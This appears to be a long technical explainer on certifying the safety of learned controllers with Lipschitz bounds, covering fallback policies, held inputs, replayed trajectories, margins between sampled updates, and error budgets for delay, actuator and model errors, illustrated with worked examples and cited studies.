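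Finally, the test requires the Lipschitz constants to exist. Lv and colleagues assume that they do for the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set can lack a Lipschitz constant. The square root, for example, is continuous between 0 and 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, are therefore wrong to infer from continuity on such a set that the dynamics and the policy have Lipschitz constants. The speed at which water drains from a tank is proportional to the square root of the water's depth, so for a tank that can run empty, L_x may be infinite, and then no grid is fine enough for the test.

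## What must the fallback policy satisfy, and can its constant be dropped?

Physics determines L_x and L_u, but engineers choose the fallback policy and so have some control over L_π. Some of the best fallback policies switch abruptly between inputs, so they have no finite L_π. A certificate can still cover them if the controller uses the same input at every state near a given checked state, because the test then no longer depends on L_π.

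### Why only the fallback needs an offline certificate

A safety filter tests each input u that the task controller proposes by computing V(f(x, u)) at the actual state x, so it needs no margin to cover unchecked states. The task controller can therefore be a large, frequently retrained neural network whose Lipschitz constant is unknown.

In the worked example, the system is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with V = 1 − |x| and the fallback policy −0.9x. If the task controller proposes u = 0 at x = 0.8, the next state would be 0.96, which has a value of 0.04, so the filter accepts. At x = 0.9, the same input would lead to 1.08, outside S, so the filter applies the fallback input of −0.81, which takes the system to 0.27. This assumes that the filter has the exact state and dynamics. An error in either would require a margin here too.

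The filter could check the fallback policy online in the same way, but if that check failed, the machine would have nothing else to fall back on. The offline certificate proves that the check passes at every state in S. It has to cover all of S because the task controller can take the system to states that the fallback policy would never reach. In the example, the fallback policy always moves the system towards 0, but the task controller moved it from 0.8 to 0.96.

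*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes an online filter without a certified fallback. The filter stores states together with inputs known to be safe there. At a new state, it interpolates between the inputs stored for nearby states and uses L_x and L_u to bound how far the next state can lie from a verified safe one. If the bound is too large, the controller applies a conservative default input or starts retraining. Neither response is proven to keep the system safe, and retraining may be too slow for a fast machine.

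The filter does show where L_π comes from. It knows both the stored input uᵢ and the new input u, so it can use the actual difference between them. In terms of the safety value, a check at a stored state xᵢ covers the input u at a nearby state x if

V(f(xᵢ, uᵢ)) ≥ L_V (L_x ‖x − xᵢ‖ + L_u ‖u − uᵢ‖).

An offline certificate needs L_π only because it has to bound ‖u − uᵢ‖ before anyone knows which state the system will be in.

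### Policies that switch

Much of the literature simply assumes that L_π exists. Berkenkamp and colleagues restrict their search to policies with a given Lipschitz constant, to keep the closed-loop map Lipschitz. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) assumes a constant L_π for its neural policy and combines it with Lipschitz bounds on the dynamics. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) extends sampled checks to a whole region by assuming that the value, the policy and the model are all Lipschitz. (Its test uses the rate at which the value changes over time, so it also needs a limit on how fast the slope of the value changes. A Lipschitz constant for the value doesn't provide one.)

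Optimal safety control often breaks this assumption. Wang and colleagues define the fallback policy as the one that picks the input with the highest safety value at each state. The best input is the largest one allowed if the value rises steadily with the input, and the smallest if it falls steadily. Where the direction changes, the policy jumps from one extreme to the other, which control engineers call *bang-bang* control. The car's fallback policy also jumps, because it commands −5 m/s² at any positive speed and 0 at standstill.

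In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, suppose the fallback policy applies −0.6 when x is positive and +0.6 when x is negative. From any state in S, the next state lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so S is invariant with a margin. But two states 0.001 apart on either side of 0 receive inputs that differ by 1.2, which is 1,200 times the distance between the states. This ratio grows without limit as the states move closer together, so L_π and the composition constant are both infinite.

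Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the constant finite but still large. A ramp 0.01 wide has L_π = 120, which gives a composition constant of 121.2. Since the smallest next value is 0.4, the test needs about 300 checks to certify the system, compared with three under the policy −0.9x.

Smoothing can also make a policy less safe. Suppose we smooth the car's policy so that below 0.5 m/s it brakes just hard enough to stop within one step. The commanded deceleration is then 10v, up to the limit of 5 m/s², so L_π = 10. At 0.25 m/s the car stops in 12.5 millimetres instead of 6.25, so a car with exactly enough room under the original policy would hit the wall.

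For some tasks, no continuous policy works. Suppose a boat is about to pass a post and must end the next step at least 1 metre to the left or right of it. The boat can move sideways by up to 1 metre per step, so it has to steer almost fully right if it starts slightly right of the post's centre line, and almost fully left if it starts slightly left. A continuous policy that does both must steer straight ahead from some position in between, and from there the boat hits the post.

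Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, therefore explicitly assume that a Lipschitz policy can stabilise the system, and note that this holds for controllable linear systems. Their method trains a policy to imitate an expert while keeping its Lipschitz constant below a chosen cap. A lower cap makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the measured state, but their experiments suggest that it also worsens performance when the measurements are accurate.

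A cap on L_π makes the composition constant smaller, but it can make the test harder to pass. Changing the policy in the worked example from −0.9x to −0.5x lowers the constant from 2.1 to 1.7. But the weaker policy moves the system inward less, so the smallest next value falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the largest ε that passes falls from 0.33 to 0.18. With a cap below 0.2, no policy can keep the system in S, because the inputs at −1 and 1, which are 2 apart, must differ by at least 0.4.

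Real actuators have limits, so controllers usually clip a commanded input to the nearest allowed one. This doesn't raise L_π in the Euclidean norm if the allowed inputs form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), because clipping to such a set never moves two commands farther apart. A policy with slope 10 still has L_π of at most 10 after clipping to the car's braking range.

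Clipping a command to the nearest allowed input can amplify changes in the command if the allowed range has a gap or if the certificate uses a norm other than the Euclidean one. An engine that must either be off or run at half power or more has such a gap, so clipping makes its power jump from 0 to 0.5 when the command passes 0.25. The norm matters when the limits link several inputs. Suppose the second of two actuators always moves half as far as the first. Euclidean clipping then turns the command (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.4) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged. The sum of the coordinate changes grows from 1 to 1.2, so a certificate that uses this sum as its norm, as the one by Badings and colleagues does, would have to raise L_π by 20 percent. If each input has its own separate limits, clipping raises neither the sum nor the largest coordinate change.

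### One input for a whole ball

The composition constant contains L_u L_π because two nearby states receive different inputs. We can avoid this by giving them the same input. Call the set of states within ε of a checked state xᵢ its *ball*, and suppose the controller applies the held input π(xᵢ) everywhere in that ball. Then

‖f(x, π(xᵢ)) − f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))‖ ≤ L_x ε,

and the test becomes

V(f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))) ≥ L_V L_x ε.

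In the worked example, the constant falls from 2.1 to 1.2, and the largest ε that passes rises from 0.33 to 0.58. Two checks, at −0.5 and 0.5, now cover S. Both give a next value of 0.85, which exceeds the margin of 0.6.

The gain is much larger for the switching policy, because the jump no longer matters. Three checks at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 are enough, with ε = 1/3 and a margin of 0.4, whereas the ramp needed about 300. The outer two checks give a next value of 0.8. At 0 the controller can hold either +0.6 or −0.6, and both give exactly 0.4.

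Held inputs can also certify the boat. If it steers fully right from any position between 0 and 0.2 metres right of the centre line, it ends at least 1 metre to the right, and steering fully left works the same way on the other side. The two balls have to meet at the centre line, because any single input for a ball that straddles it would steer the boat into the post from some positions. Spare control authority makes the placement of the grid less important. If the boat could move 1.1 metres per step, a ball of radius 0.1 metres centred on the line would also pass.

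Any allowed input that passes the test at xᵢ can serve as the held input, so if π(xᵢ) fails, the computer can search for another. This brings the certificate close to control invariance, but the held-input test is slightly stricter because one input has to work for a whole ball of states.

The certificate applies only if the controller finds a ball that contains the current state and applies the input checked for that ball. On a regular grid, the controller can easily do this by rounding the state to the nearest grid point and evaluating π there. The certificate doesn't cover evaluating π at the actual state, even though that might seem more precise. If the measured state is slightly wrong, the controller may pick a neighbouring ball, so ε has to be large enough to allow for the error.

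The controller also gives up feedback within the step. With the policy −0.9x, two states that start 0.1 apart are 0.03 apart after one step, because each receives an input suited to it. If both receive the same input, they end up 0.12 apart. So for this system 1.2 is the true rate of change under held inputs, while 2.1 is an overestimate. A single check would be enough with the true slope of 0.3 under the policy, but it can't work with a held input, because no single input keeps both −1 and 1 inside S.

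At the next update, the controller measures the state again and selects a new ball, so the error within a ball doesn't build up from step to step.

### Replaying a whole trajectory

Li and colleagues hold inputs for many steps instead of one. They also have a different aim, which is to certify that a system reaches a target without violating any constraint on the way, whatever disturbances it meets. They describe the task with a reward function r, which is positive exactly when the state is in the target, and a constraint function c, which is positive exactly when the state satisfies the constraints.

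The computer simulates the learned policy from a state x̄₀ for T steps without disturbances and records the states x̄₀, x̄₁, … and the inputs. It then works out what would happen if a system started anywhere within ε of x̄₀ and received the same inputs while disturbances acted on it.

Let eₜ be the largest possible distance between the actual and the recorded state after t steps. Suppose each disturbance has size at most W, and let L_w be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the disturbance. Both systems receive the same input, so one step multiplies the existing distance by at most L_x and adds at most L_w W:

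eₜ₊₁ ≤ L_x eₜ + L_w W.

The distance starts at e₀ ≤ ε. After one step it is at most L_x ε + L_w W, and after two steps at most L_x² ε + (1 + L_x) L_w W. In general,

eₜ ≤ L_xᵗ ε + (1 + L_x + … + L_xᵗ⁻¹) L_w W.

Let eₜ be this bound. Since r and c have Lipschitz constants L_r and L_c, the actual reward at step t is at least r(x̄ₜ) − L_r eₜ, and the actual constraint value is at least c(x̄ₜ) − L_c eₜ. If the lower bound on the reward is positive at some step up to T, and the lower bound on the constraint value is positive at every step until then, the recorded inputs take every state in the ball safely to the target.

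The test uses neither L_π nor L_V and never evaluates the learned value. Training matters only because it produces a policy whose inputs are worth recording. L_r and L_c replace L_V and are much easier to find, because engineers write r and c by hand. In the later *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), which also takes its inputs from a disturbance-free simulation, both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in position. Adding obstacles doesn't change this, because the maximum of several functions has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the largest of their individual constants.

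The cost is the factor L_xᵗ. If L_x is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps:

| L_x | Growth of the starting error, 15 steps | 30 steps | Multiple of L_w W added, 15 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 22 | 66 |
| 1.1 | 4.2 | 17.4 | 32 | 164 |
| 1.2 | 15.4 | 237 | 72 | 1,182 |

With L_x = 1.1 and a ball of radius 0.1, the starting error alone can grow to 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.74 after 30. A one-step test avoids this growth but multiplies the error by L_V. If L_c is 1 and V is on the same scale as c, the one-step test and a replayed trajectory give equal errors when L_V is 3.8 for 15 steps, or about 16 for 30 steps. If the learned value has a larger L_V, replaying the trajectory gives the smaller error.

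The growth may be an artefact of the bound. For the car, L_x = 1.1 if we measure error as the sum of the differences in distance and speed. The bound assumes that each step can increase this whole sum by 10 percent, so it allows growth by a factor of 4.2 in 15 steps and 17.4 in 30. But if two cars receive the same acceleration, the difference in their speeds stays the same and the difference in their positions grows linearly, so the sum grows by a factor of at most 2.5 in 15 steps and 4 in 30.

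The growth does occur in the unstable system x⁺ = 1.2x + u. Under the policy u = −0.9x, a recorded trajectory that starts at 0 stays there, and every input is 0. Replaying those inputs from x = 0.1 takes the system out of S on the 13th step. With feedback, the policy would bring the state to 0.03 in one step and closer to 0 with each later step. Replayed inputs are therefore better suited to reaching a target soon than to staying safe indefinitely. Lasting safety would require the target to lie inside a set that has its own invariance certificate.

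Li and colleagues also propose a test based on *second-order cone programming*, an efficiently solvable type of convex optimisation. It replays the same inputs but replaces the growing ball with upper and lower linear bounds on each coordinate of the next state. A speed error can then affect the position without widening the bounds on every other coordinate. The test finds the worst value of each target or constraint condition over all the states these bounds allow. The Lipschitz test is faster, but Li and colleagues show that the cone-programming test can be less conservative if it represents the target and the constraints exactly and its set of possible states lies inside the Lipschitz ball.

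### The drone race and the highway

The twelve state variables of the drone race are the positions and velocities of two drones in three dimensions. The controlled drone starts behind the other and must overtake it on the way to a gate with a radius of 0.3 metres. It must also avoid the airflow beneath its opponent, and the opponent's acceleration is uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². In the highway task, which has ten state variables, a car overtakes one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. The certificates covered the next 15 steps in the race and the next 30 on the highway.

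Li and colleagues ran simulations with random disturbances from three groups of starting states and measured how often the learned policy succeeded:

| Starting states | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| A large region of the state space | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| The set that the learned value marks as successful | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| The set certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

In the drone race, the learned policy failed from about one in nine of the states that the learned value marked as safe. Certification removed these failures, but the table has no row for the set certified by the Lipschitz test.

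Part of the improvement in the race may come from easier starting states. A competing learning method also improved, from 80.1 percent in the learned set to 99.5 percent in the certified set, even though the certificate used another policy's inputs. This explanation doesn't work for the highway, where all three competing methods did slightly worse in the certified set than in the learned one.

These success rates don't directly test the theorem, because the simulations ran the learned policy, which reacts to the state at every step, while the proof covers the recorded inputs. A controller could combine the two by following the policy as long as a new certificate passes at each state, and replaying the rest of the last certified sequence if one fails. The proof would then apply, with the recorded inputs as the fallback.

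The team also flew real drones from 50 starting states in the set certified by cone programming, and the controlled drone overtook its opponent every time. A few other runs ended in crashes, which the team excluded as outliers and attributed to low batteries and to sunlight interfering with the motion-capture system that tracked the drones. The exclusions are reasonable for testing this certificate, which assumes working motors and covers only the opponent's acceleration as a disturbance. But a certificate for using the drone in practice would have to cover the causes of these crashes. Even without the crashes, 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

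Both tests run fast enough to repeat ten times a second for a ball of radius 0.1 around the current state. The computation needed for one check grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the number of steps. Covering a whole region in advance takes far more computation. With twelve variables, a regular grid of such balls needs about 10¹⁵ checks for a region only one unit wide in each variable. Online certification avoids this by checking only a ball centred on the measured state, so there is also no need to find the right ball.

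Li and colleagues estimated the volumes of the learned set and the two certified sets by testing 10,000 random states. They plot the volumes against the discount factor γ but don't give figures in the text. Their discounting doesn't change the sign of any margin, so γ can't change whether a particular recorded trajectory passes. It affects the certified sets only through the policy that training produces. A small γ makes the learned set too small, because states that reach the target late get values near zero, and numerical errors can then flip the sign. Training becomes unstable when γ is large.

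They chose γ = 0.95 for both tasks and report that this makes the value function Lipschitz, which their theorem guarantees when γL_x is below 1. If they relied on this condition, L_x was below about 1.053, and the starting error grew by a factor of at most 2.2 over 15 steps and 4.7 over 30. These factors are far smaller than with L_x = 1.1, so a small reduction in L_x can matter more than a finer grid when the horizon is long.

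*Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a presentation of this and related work, calls the method "conservative by design". It also warns that conditions in use may differ from those in training, because the value and the policy are learned offline. If the only effect is that the policy performs badly, fewer states pass the test, but those that pass are still safe. However, the certificate can be wrong if the dynamics change or the disturbances exceed W.

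### Measuring the growth instead of bounding it

In *From Global to Local*, a follow-up from the same Berkeley group, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) replace the factor L_xᵗ with a measurement. They draw pairs of nearby starting states at random, simulate both with the same recorded inputs, and use the largest distance seen at each step as the bound. This avoids the exponential growth of the Lipschitz bound, but the guarantee becomes statistical. With 158 pairs, they state with 99.9 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of cases drawn from the same distribution are unsafe but pass the test.

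That figure looks too optimistic. The 10 percent applies to each step's bound separately, but the certificate uses the bounds for many steps at once, and different pairs may exceed them at different steps. The simulations ran for 30 steps, and a joint guarantee on 30 bounds would need about 740 pairs by the paper's own sample-size formula.

Smith and colleagues then enlarge the certified region online. When the system is outside this region, the computer simulates the policy from random states in a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and shrinks the ball until no simulated run fails. In a simulation of the same drone race, with 500 starting states, the complete method succeeded more often than every alternative tested, including the learned policy alone. It was still too slow for real-time use, because each decision took 126 milliseconds on average and the controller had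 to act every 100 milliseconds.

Their method also assigns the roles differently from a safety filter. The learned policy acts inside the certified regions, and a model-based controller takes over outside them. This controller simulates many random input sequences and favours the best. It was active in 38 percent of the steps, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safety there. In a safety filter, the uncertified controller acts only while the system remains in a set where the fallback policy has a certificate.

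## What margin is needed between control updates, and for delay and actuator error?

The one-step test compares the state at one control update with the state at the next. It assumes that the controller has the exact current state, the actuators deliver the commanded input, and the model predicts the next state without error. A real machine also moves between updates, and its measurements are slightly inaccurate and delayed. Larger margins can cover these effects.

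### Between two updates

Suppose a trolley on a rail must not pass the 10-metre mark, so V = 10 − p, where p is its position in metres. Every 0.1 seconds the controller sets the acceleration, which can be up to 10 m/s² in either direction. If the trolley is at the mark and moving forward at 0.5 m/s, full braking brings it back to the mark at the next update. V is 0 at both updates, but halfway between them the trolley is 1.25 cm past the mark.

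To rule this out, we need to know how fast the state can move. Let M be its top speed, the greatest distance it can cover in state space per second. V can then change by at most L_V M per second. At time t after the update at x_k, V is therefore at least V(x_k) − L_V M t. The next update, at x_{k+1}, comes T − t later, so V is also at least V(x_{k+1}) − L_V M (T − t). Adding the two bounds cancels t:

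2V(x(t)) ≥ V(x_k) + V(x_{k+1}) − L_V M T.

V therefore stays non-negative throughout the step if

V(x_k) + V(x_{k+1}) ≥ L_V M T.

Without more knowledge of the system, no weaker condition guarantees safety, because the state could move straight toward the boundary at maximum speed and cross it before turning back.

A state on the boundary of S can rarely meet this condition. Its value is 0, so the next value would have to be L_V M T, which the system can reach only by moving straight inward at top speed for the whole step. This problem can be avoided by certifying a smaller set, the states with V(x) ≥ ½L_V M T. If every step that starts in the smaller set also ends in it, any two consecutive values add up to at least L_V M T, so V never becomes negative between updates. In the one-step test, this raises the required next value by ½L_V M T.

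*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) uses a related buffer online. A control barrier function marks safe states by its sign, as V does, and has a limit on how fast it may fall. The usual discrete-time version compares V at consecutive updates, so it guarantees safety only at those moments. The zero-order version also requires V at the next update to be at least L_V M T, which keeps V non-negative during the step whatever its present value. It can also handle constraints that depend on the input, such as a limit that stops a robot from rolling over on uneven ground. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) extends the method to uncertain dynamics and to safe sets that change as obstacles move.

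For a constraint on the state alone, the full buffer has the same problem at the boundary, because it requires the fastest possible rise in V. One simulation by Tan and colleagues uses the trolley system above with a buffer of 0.01. Their formula requires at least 1, because the speed of the state includes the acceleration. The simulated run stayed safe, but 0.01 isn't enough from every state. At 9.99 metres and 0.5 m/s, full braking satisfies the condition with their settings and returns the trolley to 9.99 metres at the next update, but the trolley passes the mark by 2.5 mm in between.

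### Smaller margins from the second derivative

The trolley overshoots by so little because its speed cannot change instantly. If V̇, the rate at which V changes over time, rises by at most H per second, V can dip below the straight line between its values at two updates by at most HT²/8. For the trolley, H is 10, so the dip is at most 0.0125 metres, which equals the overshoot in the example. Certifying the states with V ≥ HT²/8 is then enough to cover the time between updates. Halving T divides this margin by four but only halves ½L_V M T.

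Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, found a similar gain for controllers that check a condition on V̇ at each update. In continuous time the condition is V̇ ≥ −α(V), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It lets V fall, but more slowly as the boundary approaches. When the controller holds its input, the condition can hold at the update and fail later in the step, so they require

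V̇ ≥ −α(V) + ν

at the update. They call ν the *controller margin*. A large ν makes the controller steer or brake harder than necessary. The *physical margin* is the largest value of V at which the right-hand side is zero. It measures how far inside the boundary the system may have to stop approaching.

The margin ν can be chosen in four ways. The older *exponential* margin is (l₁M/l₂)(e^{l₂T} − 1), where l₂ bounds how fast V̇ changes with the state when the input is fixed, and l₁ is l₂ plus the Lipschitz constant of α(V). The *linear* margin, l₁MT, replaces the exponential with a bound of MT on how far the state can move in one step. The third margin is the largest amount by which the condition can change within a step. The *second-derivative* margin is ½ηT, where η bounds how fast V̇ can fall.

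The tests were a unicycle-like vehicle driving around an obstacle and a spacecraft turning an instrument without pointing it at the sun. For T = 0.1 and constants that hold over the whole safe set, the margins were:

| Margin | Controller margin, vehicle | Controller margin, spacecraft | Physical margin, vehicle | Physical margin, spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 9.8 |
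| Linear | 570 | 2.9 | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| Largest actual change | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Second derivative | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The table lists the smallest physical margins that any choice of α allows. For the linear margin, that minimum is L_V M T, the same as the buffer in the zero-order method. A steeper α lets the system come closer to the boundary, but l₁ grows with the slope of α, so the physical margin cannot fall below that minimum.

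Breeden and colleagues prove that the second-derivative margin is never more than half the linear one. The linear margin keeps the continuous-time condition true at every moment, so it has to cover the largest drop in V̇ over the step, which can reach ηT. The second-derivative margin only keeps V non-negative, which depends on the average drop in V̇. That average is at most ½ηT, so a margin of ½ηT is enough. The second-derivative margin also needs no allowance for changes in α(V).

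The proof takes α(V) = (γ/T)V with γ between 0 and 1. At time t into the step, V is at least V(x_k) + V̇t − ½ηt². Substituting the condition on V̇ gives

V(x(t)) ≥ (1 − γt/T) V(x_k) + ½ηt(T − t),

and neither term is negative during the step. The physical margin is then ηT²/(2γ), so a controller that updates ten times as often can go a hundred times closer to the boundary. If some input can always make V rise at a positive rate near the boundary, a short enough T also guarantees that an input satisfying the condition exists.

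In the vehicle simulation, the controllers with exponential and linear margins turned away from the target instead of driving around the obstacle, even when the linear margin used local constants. Local constants only have to hold for states reachable in one step. In the spacecraft test, the linear margin worked with local constants but failed with global ones. When the vehicle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide, it got through only with the second-derivative margins and stopped with the best alternative.

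More recent work also uses second-order bounds. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) expands the barrier function to second order in time to account for the input being held between updates. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) adds a local second-order margin to a safety filter, and its simulated aircraft-turn and multirotor models stayed safe on every trajectory tested. Both papers use smooth functions. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks between its linear pieces, so V̇ can jump too and no finite H or η exists, but the margin ½L_V M T still works.

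### Accepting a slightly larger set

Another response is to allow small violations. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, call a system *practically safe* if fast enough updates keep it as close to the safe set as desired. They argue that margins containing exponentials of Lipschitz constants require exceptionally high update rates, which may be impractical and may excite vibrations the model leaves out. They guarantee practical safety only at the update times, reasoning that violations between fast updates can be inconsequential or even undetectable.

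Whether a violation matters depends on what lies just outside S. If the car's safe set ends half a metre from the wall, straying a centimetre outside it does no harm, but if V = 0 means contact with the wall, any violation is a crash. In the first case, an engineer can certify a slightly larger set instead, but still has to show that the system stays in it between updates.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) derives how far a system can stray when a controller designed for continuous time holds its input between updates. By the end of a step, the state can have moved up to MT since the controller computed the input, so the held input can differ from the intended one by up to L_π M T. A one-step certificate doesn't need an extra term for this difference, because F already models holding π(x) for the whole step.

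They also show how to avoid violations altogether by adding a term to the input that pushes V upward. In a cruise-control simulation that started on the boundary, the original controller left the safe set at every update rate tested, while the adjusted controller stayed inside when updates were fast enough. But the required rate depends on constants that they say are hard to find in practice. Alternatively, they let the controller hold each input until the barrier condition is about to fail. This usually means fewer updates, but it requires monitoring the state continuously.

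### Constants for the sampled system

L_x and L_u describe the change over a whole step, while physical models usually give rates. Suppose the state moves according to ẋ = g(x, u). Let a be a Lipschitz constant of g in the state and b one in the input. Take two copies of the system that start a distance d(0) apart and hold inputs that differ by Δu. The distance between them then grows at a rate of at most

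a d(t) + b Δu.

*Grönwall's inequality* turns this limit on the growth rate into a limit on the distance itself:

d(T) ≤ e^{aT} d(0) + (b/a)(e^{aT} − 1) Δu.

The factor in front of d(0) is a valid L_x and the factor in front of Δu is a valid L_u, so

L_x = e^{aT} and L_u = (b/a)(e^{aT} − 1).

If a = 0, then L_x = 1 and L_u = bT. For the car, a = b = 1 when distance is measured as the sum of the changes in position and speed. At T = 0.1, the formulas give L_x = 1.105 and L_u = 0.105, very close to the exact values of 1.1 and 0.105.

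The running example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, is the continuous system ẋ = 1.82x + 9.12u sampled every T = 0.1 seconds. Grönwall's formulas give its exact constants, L_x = 1.2 and L_u = 1, but their bounds can be far too large for a system that contracts. For ẋ = −x, the constant a is 1 and the bound grows as e^T, although trajectories approach each other as e^{−T}. *Is Lipschitz Continuity Preserved under Sampled-Data Discretization?* (Abbaszadeh, 2016) also considers a *one-sided* Lipschitz constant, which bounds the rate at which two states move apart and can be negative. Replacing every a in the formulas for L_x and L_u with this constant, including the one in the factor b/a, gives valid bounds in the Euclidean norm. For ẋ = −x, L_x then becomes e^{−T}.

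Abbaszadeh also derives constants for approximate sampled models, but these may not hold for the real system. The simplest approximation, Euler's method, assumes that ẋ stays constant during the step, which gives L_x = 1 + aT. For the running example this is 1.182, below the true value of 1.2. A certificate that uses the Euler constant needs an extra term for the approximation error.

The continuous version of the running example also shows that the margin between updates can be larger than necessary. Under the policy −0.9x, the state moves at up to about 7.7 units per second, so ½L_V M T is 0.38, and the certificate would shrink S from between −1 and 1 to between −0.62 and 0.62. This system needs no such margin because, with one state variable and a constant input, the state cannot turn around during a step and so always stays between its values at the two updates.

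### Why a faster loop is not enough

Updating more often shrinks the margin between updates, but it makes the checks at the updates harder to pass. As T approaches 0, L_x approaches 1 and L_u approaches 0, so the margin for unchecked states approaches L_V ε. The system also has less time to move inward during each step. A state on the boundary gains at most L_V M T in one step, so a check there can pass only if ε is at most MT, and a loop that runs ten times as fast needs an ε about ten times smaller.

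The running example behaves this way if the grid includes the ends of S:

| Update period | Largest ε that passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.01 s | 0.058 | 19 |
| 0.001 s | 0.0063 | 160 |

With six state variables, a regular grid with a ten times smaller ε needs a million times as many checks.

Placing the checked states better can lessen this effect. In the running example, checks at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 still pass at a period of 0.001 seconds, because the outer two states have a value of 1/3 and their balls only have to reach the boundary at their edges. With more state variables, a ball centred ε inside a smooth boundary may touch it at just one point. Finitely many such balls cannot cover the boundary, so some checked states have to lie closer than ε to it.

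The fallback policy can also run at a slower rate than the task controller. For example, the safety filter may update every millisecond, while the fallback policy, once it takes over, holds each input for 0.1 seconds. If the fallback policy always finishes its step before it hands control back, the certificate uses the longer period, and the margin between updates must use it too.

### The full error budget

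Errors in measurement and actuation add further terms. Let x be the true state when a new input takes effect. The controller computes the input from an estimate that had an error of up to e_x when the sensors took the measurement. If the measurement is τ seconds old, the state has since moved by up to Mτ, so the estimate may be e_x + Mτ away from x. The actuator then adds an error of up to e_u. Compared with the input at a checked state xᵢ within ε of x, the actual input can therefore differ by

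L_π (ε + e_x + Mτ) + e_u.

L_u converts this into a difference between next states. The different starting state adds L_x ε, and an error of up to w in the model's predicted next state adds w. Multiplying the total by L_V gives the required margin:

L_V [ (L_x + L_u L_π) ε + L_u L_π (e_x + Mτ) + L_u e_u + w ].

The first term is the margin for unchecked states from the original test. In the running example, with L_V = 1, L_x = 1.2, L_u = 1 and L_π = 0.9, the terms could be:

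| Source of error | Size | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the checked state, ε | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Estimation error, e_x | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Movement since the measurement, Mτ | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Actuator error, e_u | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Model error, w | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 0.162 |

The smallest next value in S is 0.7, so the checks pass easily. A finer grid can reduce only the first row. The other four rows add up to 0.057, and if the next value at any state in S is below that, no grid can certify the policy. If the margin between updates is also needed, the total grows by ½L_V M T, and the checks have to cover the smaller set.

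The budget assumes that one measurement sets the input for the whole step. If the controller takes a new measurement halfway through and changes the input, the system no longer follows the map F that the computer checked. The actuator error may vary during the step as long as it never exceeds e_u, because Grönwall's inequality still applies. If a step can last up to σ seconds too long or too short, the next state can be off by up to Mσ, so an engineer needs to add Mσ to w.

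With one held input per ball, the estimate determines the ball, so the true state may be ε + e_x + Mτ from the checked state. The margin becomes

L_V [ L_x (ε + e_x + Mτ) + L_u e_u + w ].

For the same errors, this is 0.126. Holding the input reduces the budget for unchecked states by 0.045, but each unit of estimation error then adds 1.2 to the total instead of 0.9. If the policy switches abruptly, only the held-input budget is finite.

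### Predicting through a delay

The margin for a known delay can be smaller than the full L_V L_u L_π Mτ. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) describes a controller that stores the inputs it has sent but that have not yet taken effect. It simulates the system under those inputs to predict the state in which the next input will start to act, then applies the safety condition at that predicted state. The first input is also delayed, so the system must start in a state from which it stays safe without any input until the first one takes effect.

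Prediction removes the movement Mτ from the budget, but the estimation error can grow by a factor of e^{aτ} over the delay, and the model adds its own error. In the running example, Mτ = 0.02 corresponds to a delay of about 2.6 milliseconds, over which the estimation error would grow by only half a percent. With an accurate model, prediction would therefore remove almost all of the 0.018 that the delay contributes.

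Singletary and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that falls over without control. The robot had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. A filter without margins kept it there at 40 updates per second, but failed at 20 updates per second and also when its inputs arrived 30 milliseconds late. The version with margins for the held input and the estimation error kept the robot safe.

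Their proof requires that two copies of the system never move farther apart when they receive the same inputs, which means that L_x is at most 1 in a suitable norm. The Segway doesn't have this property, so they add an inner feedback loop that provides it. In a one-step certificate, such a loop would be part of the dynamics f, and its measurement errors would belong in w.

### Measuring the model error

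The term w must bound the model error at every state and input the certificate covers, but engineers can compare the model with the real system in only finitely many cases. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) considers the *shortfall*, the amount by which the real next value falls below the predicted one. The shortfall's Lipschitz constant in the state is at most L_V times the sum of the real system's L_x and the model's L_x. These two constants add because the real and predicted next states may move in opposite directions. The input constants combine in the same way.

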